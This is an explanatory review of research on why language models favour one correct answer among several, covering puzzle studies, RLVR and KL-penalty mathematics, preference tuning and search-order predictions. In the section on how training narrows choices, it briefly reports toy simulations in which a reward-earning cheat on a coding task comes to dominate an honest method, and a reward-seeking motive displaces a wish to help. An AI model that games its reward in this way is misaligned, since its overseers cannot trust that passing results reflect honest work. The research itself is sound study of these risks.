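### Tools and programming languages

Huang and Liu cite studies that found models have systematic preferences when choosing tools and programming languages. These preferences are harder to interpret than a preference for 17 because the options are rarely fully equal.

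Suppose an agent can call two weather services that return identical forecasts, and it calls the first nine times out of ten. If it is responding to the service's name, its place in the list or the wording of its description, this is a preference among equally correct options. But if the first service is cheaper or fails less often, choosing it is good judgement. A researcher could separate these explanations by swapping the two descriptions while leaving the services unchanged. If the agent then favours the second service, the underlying service can't be the reason for its choice.

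Programming languages are even less interchangeable. A script that renames files can be written correctly in several languages, but the user may have only one of them installed. A model may also make fewer mistakes in the language it has seen most often. In that case, its preference for that language raises output quality by reducing the number of broken scripts. Unless the programs would work equally well for the user, a language preference is not evidence about output policy alone.

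Puzzles avoid most of these problems, since no valid colouring of a graph is more useful than another. However, one solution may still be easier to find.

### Are people more varied?

Perhaps anyone who solves these puzzles would tend to choose the same easy solution. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, tested this by giving 100 puzzles to people and to three models. Each puzzle had between three and eight solutions, and there were 20 puzzles of each of five kinds:

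- *arithmetic*: combine four numbers to make 24
- *maze*: find a shortest path
- *rooks*: place rooks on a board with blocked squares so that no two share a row or column
- *Minesweeper*: find a cell that must be safe, or one that must contain a mine
- *Sudoku*: find a legal cell for a given digit

The final sample of 104 American adults, recruited online, each attempted all 100 puzzles and solved 90.5% of them on average. Each model answered every puzzle 100 times, and at least 98% of its answers were valid. Wang and colleagues discarded the wrong answers and measured the variety of the rest with normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the choice among solutions divided by its maximum for that puzzle. A score of 0 means that every correct answer was the same, and 1 means that the answers were spread evenly across the solutions. For example, a 97/1/1/1 split among four solutions scores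 0.12.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

People's answers varied more than the models' on every kind of puzzle. The gap was small for Gemini on arithmetic and very large for GPT-5.6 Sol on Sudoku, where the model almost always chose the same cell.

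But the human figures combine the answers of about a hundred people, while each model's figures come from asking one system a hundred times. If each person always chose the same cell but different people chose different cells, the human answers would still look highly varied. The main study gave each person each puzzle only once, so it can't show how much one person's answers would vary.

The table suggests that if a hundred people asked the same model to solve a problem instead of solving it themselves, much of the variety in their answers would disappear. The group's variety is the right comparison for that case, but the table doesn't show whether a model is more likely than one person to keep giving the same answer.

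The procedure also differed in a way that may have made people's answers more varied. People had up to four attempts at a puzzle and learned when an answer was wrong, but the models had one attempt. A rejected first answer might have led someone to a different solution than they would otherwise have given. In a companion experiment with altered puzzles, 11% to 24% of the final correct answers followed at least one rejected attempt. The extra attempts seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.91 against 0.02, though they could matter for smaller gaps.

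Neither instructing the models to answer as a human participant would nor raising their reasoning effort setting consistently brought their choices closer to those of people. On average, both changes tended to reduce variety slightly.

The companion experiment suggests that people and models also choose answers in different ways. Wang and colleagues highlighted some cells of a Sudoku or Minesweeper board, or mirrored the board. Neither change affects which answers are logically valid, once the mirrored cells are matched to the originals. The models' choices shifted a great deal, whereas people's choices shifted less with highlighting and little with mirroring. People were more influenced by the puzzle they had just solved.

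### Do different models choose the same answer?

Someone who dislikes one model's default could ask another, but this helps less if both have the same default. On Hou and Tang's abstract puzzles, pairs of the three main models shared a default 63% to 81% of the time, compared with about 30% if one of them had chosen evenly. On ZebraLogic, the figures were 66% to 77%, compared with about 39%. The larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, agreed with the others at least as often.

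Memorised published answers do not seem to explain why the models agree. Each ZebraLogic puzzle originally had a single solution, which remained valid after Hou and Tang removed some of the clues. If the models had memorised that solution, they should have agreed on it especially often. It accounted for 33% of their shared defaults, less than the 42% expected if they had chosen evenly and independently.

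The models do respond similarly to changes in how a puzzle is presented. When Hou and Tang relabelled the values in the abstract puzzles, both models in a pair switched to the same new default on 64% to 75% of the problems, compared with 22% to 27% expected by chance. This fits Hou and Tang's proposal that the models behave as if they searched for a solution in a similar order.

Wang and colleagues likewise found that the three models' choices resembled one another more than they resembled people's, most clearly for rooks, Minesweeper and Sudoku. But the overlap is far from complete. On ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight replies from one model with four from each of two models. For all 21 pairs of models, the mixed set contained more distinct solutions than the two single-model sets did on average. The gain was 0.12 to 0.27 solutions, which is modest but useful, since eight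 replies from a single model often contain fewer than two distinct solutions.

Open-ended writing is harder to judge because it has no list of valid answers. The best-known claim of convergence comes from Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined several of its main results, partly using responses that Jiang and colleagues shared.

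The leading example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues gave it to 25 models, 50 times each, and reported two main clusters of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in 3.3%, and many other comparisons made up the rest. A river also appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 newer models.

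This corrects the description but hardly makes the models look varied, since a pool in which nine responses in ten use one metaphor is more concentrated than a pool divided evenly between two. A stronger objection is that time was an unusually favourable example. Among the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, individual models' responses were most alike for time.

They also dispute how *Artificial Hivemind* measures convergence. It uses embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1. It treated values above 0.8 as evidence of convergence and compared them with responses to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity is only about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would score above 0.11.

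Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs answering the same prompt were above 0.8. That is two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas, a much smaller difference than the original comparison implied.

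Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that even the stricter baseline is built from responses written by models. If models share a style, that style may raise the baseline and hide some of the convergence. A set of human responses would help, but neither study has one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Without human responses, nobody can tell whether models compare time to a river more often than people do or are just reproducing one of the oldest human metaphors for it.

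The evidence for convergence is much stronger for puzzles than for creative writing, because researchers can count a puzzle's solutions and calculate how often two models would agree by chance.

### Can a model still give the answers it rarely chooses?

A model that nearly always gives one solution to a puzzle may be unable to produce the others, or it may just favour that one. Hou and Tang distinguish these possibilities with a test they call cued recoverability. They add facts to the puzzle until only one solution remains, then check whether the model gives it.

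In the example with E1 to E5, adding the fact that E1 takes V3 leaves only the second solution. The cue supplies one of the five values, and the model has to work out the other four. The 72 abstract puzzles had 288 solutions to test. One added value was enough to single out 197 of them, and the others needed two or three.

On these puzzles the models gave the cued solution 95% to 100% of the time on average, however many solutions the original puzzle had. This includes solutions they rarely gave without a cue. Hou and Tang ranked the solutions by the order in which someone filling in E1, then E2 and so on would reach them. On the six-solution puzzles, for example, the last-ranked solution appeared in only 4% to 10% of uncued replies.

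Cued success was lower on ZebraLogic, at 77% to 100%. The models reached other solutions about as often as the default, with differences of at most two percentage points, so unfamiliar solutions do not explain the lower success. All these figures are averages, so a model could still fail on a particular solution.

Hou and Tang also tried to make a preference stronger before testing the alternatives. They left one of OLMo's earlier answers in the conversation and asked again. The earlier answer's share of the new replies rose by 15 points when it was the one that greedy decoding produces, and by 33 points when it was a less favoured solution. But OLMo's success at giving the other solutions, when cued with facts that required them, changed by less than one point.

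A cue that leaves a puzzle with only one solution changes what the test measures. Every correct reply must then give that solution, so the model's success rate is P for the narrower puzzle. Without the cue, the share of replies that give that solution depends on q for the original puzzle. A solution can therefore appear in 4% of replies without a cue and 98% with one.

The same point reconciles Hou and Tang's results with the 512-reply runs. In those runs, GPT-5.6 Sol received the same prompt 512 times, and the prompt always allowed several solutions. The runs test which solutions the model gives when nothing in the prompt favours one, while adding a cue tests which solutions it can give with more information. As d'Aliberti and colleagues say, a model that has settled on two colourings may not find the rest however often someone repeats the question, but it might still give another if the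 user fixed the colour of one more point.

Neither study gave such cues to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would probably succeed with them on the graph problems. Fixing another colour produces an easier problem of the same kind, and the model got all 1,024 of its Level 3 replies right. It is less clear how the model would do on MathIR, where the solutions are different routes to the same value of x. No added fact about x can single out one route, so a cue would have to specify which step to take. This would test whether the model can follow an instruction rather than whether it can find the route.

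Hou and Tang stress that success with a cue also doesn't show that the model weighed the rarer solution before giving its default. Once the prompt states that E1 takes V3, the model can reach that solution by ordinary deduction, even if the solution played no part in its earlier reasoning. Success with the cue doesn't show how rare the solution is without it, either. Two models could both succeed every time with the cue, although one gives the solution in 5% of its uncued replies and the other in one in a million.

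This limits how much recoverability helps a user. A hospital planner who knows that a nurse can't work on Tuesday can add that fact, and the model will probably produce a schedule that fits. But a planner who wants to see what other schedules are possible doesn't yet know which fact to add to get one. That planner depends on how often the model offers a different schedule without being told what to change.

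## Why does training narrow the choice when every correct answer earns the same reward?

RLVR typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't favor one correct answer over another, yet training usually makes models more likely to repeat themselves.

Training seems to narrow the choice mainly because it strengthens each correct answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If the model gives one correct answer slightly more often than the others, that answer gets more reinforcement and its lead grows. Before calculating this effect, we consider a kind of training in which the lead shouldn't grow.

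### Why a KL penalty should preserve the split

Many training methods penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training began. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for it, and r(y) the reward. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the trained model's answers. Training then tries to maximise

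Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another must leave the total unchanged. This happens only if r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] has the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

**π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z**

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and points out that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. That guarantee is weak, since one in a billion counts as "some". But if two correct answers a and b earn exactly the same reward, the exponential factor cancels in their ratio:

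**π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)**

Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 50%, so its correct answers split 60/40. The optimal model under the penalty is correct 73% of the time when β is 1, 97% when β is 0.3, and over 99.99% when β is 0.1. Its correct answers still split 60/40 in all three cases, so β affects only output quality.

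The rewards have to be exactly equal. If the first answer received a reward of 1.05 instead of 1 because it was shorter, and β were 0.01, the ratio between the answers would grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. The first answer would make up more than 99% of the correct replies.

### How a small lead grows without the penalty

Without the penalty, the average reward equals the accuracy P. Any model that is always correct gets the maximum reward, whether it splits its answers 60/40, 50/50 or 100/0. The objective no longer determines the split, so the split depends on the path that training takes.

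The simplest model of that path gives each answer i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Training by gradient ascent changes each score at a rate equal to the effect of that score on P. Raising the score of a correct answer draws probability from every other answer in proportion to its size, and only the part drawn from wrong answers increases P. The rates are:

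- p_i × (1 − P) for a correct answer
- −p_i × P for a wrong answer

The log-odds of two correct answers equal the difference between their scores, z_1 − z_2, so

**d/dt ln(p_1/p_2) = (p_1 − p_2) × (1 − P)**

If the first answer is ahead and the model still makes mistakes, the right-hand side is positive and the lead grows. If the two answers are level, they stay level. Both answers earn the same reward, but the more likely one is sampled more often, so its score rises more. Adding the same amount to both scores would have left the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

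Applying these equations to the previous example gives the following path. The figures are calculated from a simplified model, not measured on a language model.

| Accuracy | First answer, share of all replies | Second answer, share of all replies | First answer, share of correct replies | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 0.48 |
| 94.5% | 69% | 26% | 73% | 0.40 |
| 99.3% | 84% | 15% | 85% | 0.26 |
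| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 93% | 0.13 |

At first the second answer becomes more common, rising from 20% to 26% of all replies, because both correct answers gain probability from the wrong one. Later, the first answer gains probability from the second. Someone who counted distinct correct answers early in training might conclude that variety was increasing.

The narrowing also slows as mistakes disappear, because the factor 1 − P weakens the push towards the leader. Reaching the third row takes almost seven times as much training as reaching the second, and reaching the fourth takes about forty times as much. Still, most of the narrowing in this example happens after accuracy passes 94%, when a developer watching only the accuracy score would see little change.

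Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, proves that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities always increases under these conditions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) also study how RLVR treats equally rewarded answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues extend the analysis to solution modes. In the limit, the mode that starts with the highest probability ends up with all of it, which is often called winner-takes-all.

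Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. This is compatible with the earlier result that the penalised optimum preserves the split for any β above zero, because a small β pulls the model back only weakly, and a training run of ordinary length may end long before the split has recovered.

Training can even favour a method that earns less reward on average for a while, if the model starts out using it much more often. Geodesic modelled a coding task with an honest method that works 80% of the time and a cheat that always earns the reward. When the cheat was rare enough at the start, training first favoured the honest method. With enough further training, the cheat became the more common method.

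A real language model is more complicated than this because its answers share the same weights. Raising the probability of one answer can also raise or lower the probability of others, and training on one problem affects the model's answers to other problems. Geodesic says its toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

### Why answers that don't come up fall behind

The equation describes the average update over all possible answers. In practice, common RLVR methods such as GRPO sample a small group of answers to each problem and compare each answer's reward with the group's average, so an answer that isn't sampled gets no credit.

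Suppose a model gives the first correct answer in four of eight draws, a wrong answer in the other four, and never the second correct answer. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct draw counts as +0.5 and each wrong draw as −0.5. In the softmax model, the first answer's score rises, the wrong answer's falls, and the second answer's stays the same. The second answer is now less likely relative to the first, although it would have earned the same reward. An answer with a 20% probability is missing from about one in six groups of eight draws.

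Rarer answers are missing far more often. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group of N draws leads to an update but doesn't contain a particular rare correct answer. If that answer has probability τ, the chance is

**(1 − τ)^N − (P − τ)^N − (1 − P)^N**

The first term is the chance that the rare answer never appears. The other two remove the groups in which every draw is correct or every draw is wrong, since these have no differences in reward to learn from. For a model with 50% accuracy and a correct answer that has a 2% chance per draw, the results are:

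| Draws per group | Chance of an update without the rare answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

Small groups of sampled answers often produce no update, and large groups usually contain the rare answer. The risk of narrowing is greatest at intermediate sizes, which are often used in practice. Yu and colleagues drew eight answers per problem, and d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 16.

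Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose for every group size. At intermediate sizes, though, most of the initial probability of a correct answer belonged to correct answers that later became less likely. With groups of 131,072, almost none of it did. Plyusov and colleagues caution that the exact boundaries depend on the starting probabilities and don't carry over to language models.

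Sampling can also lead a model to favor one answer when none was ahead at the start. Geodesic ran simulations in which the two best answers started out equally likely. The average update would have kept them equal, but chance differences in the early samples moved individual runs towards one answer or the other. Runs with larger groups and smaller learning steps varied less. A model's default answer may therefore depend partly on which correct answer it happened to produce first.

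### What RLVR did to language models

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested for narrowing directly by measuring PCMD before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods on the easiest level of each ModeBench task, going through 384 problems eight times, and then tested it on 128 new problems of the same kind. They repeated each run with five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. The largest change was in the Python task, where the model originally solved 73 of the 128 problems in more than one way. After training with a method called Dr.GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

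Smaller models narrowed even more. Averaged over the tasks, the number of correct solutions beyond the first in eight replies fell by 98% to 99% in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It fell by 42% to 72% in the two larger models tested, which have one and three billion parameters. PCMD fell by similar amounts wherever it could be measured, so a change in accuracy can't fully explain the drop.

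The Python runs of the smallest model show how a narrow policy can become hard for further training to change. Before training, a group of eight replies contained 7.99 different texts on average. Later, in all five runs, the model always gave the same reply to a given problem. Eight identical replies either all pass or all fail, so training has no difference in reward to learn from. During training, only 1.5% of the groups contained both a correct and an incorrect reply.

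More training of the same kind didn't help. When d'Aliberti and colleagues increased the number of passes from eight to twelve, the average PCMD went from 0.004 to 0.013. Increasing the group size from 16 to 24 replies gave 0.008. This fits the sampling argument, because once a model has almost stopped producing an answer, extra samples will rarely include it.

They also tried KL penalties of six strengths, from 0.001 to 0.3, on the smallest model. In PantryPlan, the untrained model already gave varied answers, with a PCMD of 0.91. The strongest penalty preserved this variety, with a final PCMD of 0.93, and the model solved 82.5% of problems at least once in eight replies. In MathIR, the same penalty left PCMD at 0.10, and the model solved 20.7% of problems. A different training method, which has the model practise stored copies of each solution it finds, reached 81.6% on MathIR with even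 less variety.

The formula for the penalised optimum may explain why the penalty lowers accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. At a β of 0.3, a model that starts at 50% accuracy can reach 97%, but one that starts at 1% can reach only 22%. The penalty limits how far the total probability of correct answers can rise, so it holds accuracy down most on problems the model rarely solves at first. It also can't add variety that the reference model lacks.

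Ordinary mathematics training narrowed the choice much less. Yu and colleagues compared the effective number of solution strategies before and after training in the Qwen2.5 runs described earlier, which went once through 8,000 problems. Depending on the RLVR method, the 3-billion-parameter models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the original number, and the 7-billion-parameter models kept between 85.9% and 96.2%. The number fell in every run, but with one run per method, a fall of a few points could easily be chance.

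The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. Training on the same 384 problems eight times probably gives an answer that is common early on more chance to displace the others than training on each of 8,000 problems once. Yu and colleagues also used a language model to group solutions by strategy, whereas ModeBench uses exact rules.

### Narrowing that happens before RLVR

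Before RLVR, developers often train the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and to learn from comparisons between pairs of answers (preference tuning). Either stage can narrow the model's choice among correct answers for reasons unrelated to a binary reward.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, explain how preference tuning does this. If a fraction p of raters prefer answer a to answer b, the standard statistical model of such comparisons gives a reward that is higher by ln[p/(1 − p)]. Putting this into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the ratio between the two answers by

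**[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)**

β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer the first answer and β is 0.1, the factor is 4 to the power of 10, or about a million. A model that at first gave the two answers equally often would then give the first answer 99.9999% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to pairs of synonyms that raters barely distinguish, and say the trained model would choose one of them nearly all the time. When β is small, almost any preference among raters is enough to cause this. If raters split 52 to 48 and the model starts out choosing each synonym equally often, training changes its split to 69/31 at a β of 0.1 and 99.97/0.03 at a β of 0.01. An exact tie between raters leaves the model's original ratio unchanged.

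They attribute this loss of variety to the KL penalty, a claim that appears to contradict Sinha and colleagues' view that the penalty opposes collapse. The formula is the same in both cases, but preference tuning gives the two answers unequal rewards, and a small β magnifies the difference. In RLVR, two correct answers earn the same reward, so there is no difference to magnify.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared several training stages built on the same base model, Llama 3.1. One test was a game of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, in which an opponent who knew the model's probabilities always searched the most likely place. A player who chose evenly among the seven would escape about 86% of the time.

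| Version | Escapes, 8 billion parameters | Escapes, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| Tulu, preference tuning | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Tulu, full training including reinforcement learning | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| Meta's own Llama-Instruct | 43.5% | 31.0% |

Results for Tulu, a published set of training methods, suggest that most of the loss occurred before reinforcement learning. The largest drop came during supervised fine-tuning at both model sizes, and the fully trained models are only two or three points below the preference-tuned ones.

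Hou and Tang found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model's default made up 64% of its valid answers to their abstract puzzles. The share was 6 points higher after preference tuning, but that version also used a different default system prompt, so preference tuning may not be the cause. After RLVR the share changed by 0.1 points, well within the range of chance. Hou and Tang didn't test the base model, so it's unclear how much of the 64% came from supervised fine-tuning.

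This is consistent with the ModeBench results. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of problem, so one solution could gradually become more likely than the others. RLVR on other tasks doesn't necessarily affect how a model fills in a logic puzzle.

Training can also create a preference, such as for a particular number. Ansari measures unevenness by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. For choices of a number from 1 to 30, the base version of gemma-3-4b had a distance of 0.135. The instruction-tuned version gave 17 nearly every time, so its distance was 0.966, almost the maximum.

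Tuning strengthened some preferences that the base models already had, but it also seems to have created a new aversion to multiples of 10. West and Potts found that 7 was already the base models' most common choice between 0 and 10, and that aligned models chose it much more often. In Ansari's tests, base models gave the lowest and highest numbers in the range less often than the others, and tuned models almost never gave them. But the base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as an even spread would predict, while the tuned models chose them at most 12% as often.

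The probability of 17 rose in 10 of Ansari's 15 pairs and fell in 5, so tuning did not give every model the same favourite. The examples and comparisons used in training may have taught the models to avoid numbers that don't look random. But the tuned versions had been through several stages of training, so the comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

### Could the narrowing be harmless?

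A model that settles on one good method may have lost nothing of value. Many of the outputs that disappear in training are different wordings of the same solution, and some of the others may be worse. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority can help when disagreement among raters is mostly noise. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and other researchers attribute much of this to random error.

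Yu and colleagues use the term "harmful collapse" only for a loss of strategies that also hurts performance, such as when a model solves fewer problems in many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar ones. By this test, some of their own runs look harmless. One 3-billion-parameter model kept 94.8% of its effective number of strategies and solved 93.6% of MATH500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, up from 92.8% before training. Another kept 83.7% and solved only 85.6%. Across methods, models that kept more strategies generally solved more problems in 64 attempts, but this comparison covers only six models at one size and five at the other.

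There is good reason to doubt that fewer correct solutions would directly cause such a loss, because the chance of at least one success in K attempts at a single problem depends only on P, not on how P is divided among the correct answers. The loss could instead arise when a habit learned on easy problems carries over to a problem where it fails. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to favour classical geometric proofs over coordinates, and may then repeat the classical approach on a difficult problem that only coordinates can solve.

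Something like this may have happened in ModeBench. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained three models on five tasks with Dr.GRPO. Individual replies became more accurate in all 15 cases, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight replies rose in only nine. The gains must have been concentrated on problems the models could already solve sometimes. A model that repeats itself tends to get all eight replies right or all eight wrong, so extra attempts help less.

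Narrowing is also risky when an answer may stop being acceptable. Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change could rule out any of the correct answers, up to a fixed number, splitting probability evenly among them leaves the most probability on acceptable answers in the worst case. The worst case rules out the model's most likely answers, and an even split makes their combined probability as small as possible. The model in the earlier hospital example nearly always gave schedule 1, so it lost almost all of its accuracy when that schedule became unacceptable and nobody updated the prompt.

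The theorem covers only the worst case and treats every correct answer as equally good. If one schedule is better for staff and unlikely to be ruled out, a hospital would probably want the model to favour it. But RLVR tends to favour whichever correct answer was most common when training began, so the result is good only to the extent that common answers are good. They may often be good, since people tend to repeat methods that work, but the verifier doesn't check whether the favoured answer is better than other correct ones.

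In some tasks, a model fails by being predictable. In West and Potts's game, every hiding place is equally good until the opponent knows which one the model prefers. The same applies to rock-paper-scissors, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct lost 67% of rounds to an opponent who knew its probabilities, compared with 49% for the base model.

A correct answer can also earn the same reward whatever the model's motive for giving it. Geodesic applied its equations to a simulated system that could complete a task from one of two motives, a wish to help or a wish for reward. Both motives produced the same behaviour in training and so earned the same reward, and the one that was more common at the start became dominant. The training curves were indistinguishable, but when the situation changed, the system continued to behave well only in runs where the wish to help had been more common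 at the start.

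## Can the preferred correct answer be predicted before the model responds?

Anyone can find a model's default by asking the same question many times. Predicting the default for a question the model has never received is harder, especially if chance events in training partly determine it. For their abstract puzzles, though, Hou and Tang found a rule that often predicts the default from the prompt alone. The model behaves as if it starts with the most constrained entity, tries values in the order the prompt states them, and reports the first complete solution it finds.

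### Two searches through the same rota

Suppose four nurses must each work a different day, and the prompt lists the days from Monday to Thursday. Ana can't work Tuesday. Ben can't work Monday. Cara can't work Monday or Tuesday, and Dan can't work Wednesday or Thursday. Four rotas satisfy these facts:

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota 1 | Monday | Wednesday | Thursday | Tuesday |
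| Rota 2 | Monday | Thursday | Wednesday | Tuesday |
| Rota 3 | Wednesday | Tuesday | Thursday | Monday |
| Rota 4 | Thursday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday |

A simple search gives each nurse the earliest day still open to them, so the schedule depends on which nurse it places first. If a nurse has no day left, the search goes back to the most recent choice and tries the next day.

Searching in name order goes as follows:

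1. Ana takes Monday, Ben takes Tuesday and Cara takes Wednesday. Dan has no day left.
2. The search goes back and moves Cara to Thursday. Dan still has no day.
3. It goes back further and moves Ben to Wednesday. Cara takes Thursday and Dan takes Tuesday, which completes rota 1.

A constrained-first search begins by counting the days open to each nurse. Cara and Dan have two each, while Ana and Ben have three, so Cara and Dan come first:

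1. Cara takes Wednesday.
2. Dan takes Monday.
3. Ana can't have Monday or Wednesday any more, so she takes Thursday.
4. Ben takes Tuesday, which completes rota 4.

Both rotas are correct, but no nurse works the same day in both. Programs that solve such problems have long used a version of the constrained-first rule called "minimum remaining values". In one variant, the program recounts the open days after each placement, which here changes the answer to rota 2. Once Cara has Wednesday, the other three nurses have two open days each. Ana takes Monday, which leaves Dan only Tuesday, and Ben gets Thursday.

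### Predictions fixed in advance

Hou and Tang formed their hypothesis from replies to the 72 abstract puzzles described earlier. They used the same replies to choose the best of eight search procedures for each model, which was always constrained-first search with a single count at the start. Because a rule chosen to fit old replies may not fit new ones, they then drew 48 new puzzles, half with four solutions and half with six, and recorded every procedure's answers before giving the puzzles to any model.

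Each puzzle came in four versions. One was the puzzle as generated, and another listed the facts in reverse order. The other two relabelled the values, one to change only the constrained-first answer and the other to change only the name-order answer. Each model received each version 32 times, making 6,144 requests in total.

The two rules predict different answers on 149 to 154 of the 192 versions, depending on the model. On these versions, constrained-first search matched far more replies than name order did:

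| | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies matching constrained-first search | 48% | 48% | 42% |
| Replies matching name order | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| Lead, in percentage points | 37 | 36 | 26 |

For gpt-oss-120b the lead was 40 points.

Despite this lead, the constrained-first prediction was wrong for more than half of the replies, and about 40% of replies matched neither rule. This is partly because the models vary their answers, so a rule that always predicts one solution can't match every reply.

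A fairer test of the rule is how often it identifies the default. Across all 192 versions, constrained-first search did so 65% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B, 69% for OLMo and 63% for gpt-oss-20b. Name order was right 19% to 25% of the time, and a random guess would average 21%. Hou and Tang added this comparison after seeing the results, but the predictions were already fixed. Constrained-first search succeeded 73% to 79% of the time on the puzzles as generated, but only 32% to 55% on the versions that tested how the models break ties between equally constrained entities.

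Because a model's replies vary, a forecast that gives each solution a probability suits it better than a single answer. Hou and Tang built one by giving each of the eight procedures a weight π_k and giving the remaining weight, π_U, to an even choice among all B solutions:

**p(w) = Σ_k π_k × [1 if procedure k reaches w, otherwise 0] + π_U / B**

For OLMo, the best fit gave 46% of the weight to constrained-first search, 20% to the variant that recounts, 6% to other procedures and 28% to an even choice. For the rota with a question about Ana's day, these weights predict rota 4 in 53% of valid replies, rota 2 in 27%, rota 1 in 13% and rota 3 in 7%. Simple name order received no weight in any of the three models. An even choice received nearly half the weight for Qwen3-1.7B and gpt-oss-20b, so the procedures leave much of those models' variation unexplained.

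On the new puzzles, the forecast assigned a geometric mean probability of 25% to 30% to the answer the model gave, a modest improvement over the roughly 20% from a uniform guess.

The search order also helps predict which solution a model gives when it doesn't give the predicted one. When six solutions were available and a model didn't give the one that constrained-first search reaches first, it gave the one reached second 29% to 40% of the time. Choosing evenly among the other five would produce that solution 20% of the time.

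### Changing the order in the prompt

If the models depend on the stated order of values, reversing that order should change their answers. For example, listing the days from Thursday to Monday changes the constrained-first answer from rota 4 to rota 1.

Hou and Tang tested this on 48 of the original puzzles. They replaced labels such as V1 and V2 with arbitrary words, since a model might otherwise prefer V1 because 1 comes before 2. They then reversed both the list of values and the order of each entity's exclusions. The share of replies giving the newly predicted solution rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 49 for OLMo and 43 for gpt-oss-20b.

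A further experiment changed the two orders separately. Reversing the list of values moved replies by 38 to 42 points, while reversing the exclusions moved them by 4 to 7. An ordered search would produce this difference, because it must check every exclusion wherever it appears in the prompt but stops at the first value that leads to a solution.

The models also responded to prompts that told them how to search. In the rota, placing Dan, Ben, Ana and Cara in that order leads to rota 3, which neither original rule predicts. Hou and Tang chose such orders so that a model could not appear to follow the instruction by repeating its usual answer.

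| Instruction on the abstract puzzles | Rise in the specified solution's share |
|---|---|
| Order of entities and order of values | 39 to 72 points |
| Order of entities only | 38 to 83 points |
| Order of values only | 13 to 31 points |

These effects are large, but reversing the list of values is better evidence about the model's usual behaviour because that prompt doesn't mention a search.

### What remains unexplained

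ZebraLogic puzzles use sentences such as "The Dane is somewhere to the right of Arnold" instead of a list of exclusions. Reversing the order of the stated values still raised the predicted solution's share by 33 to 41 points.

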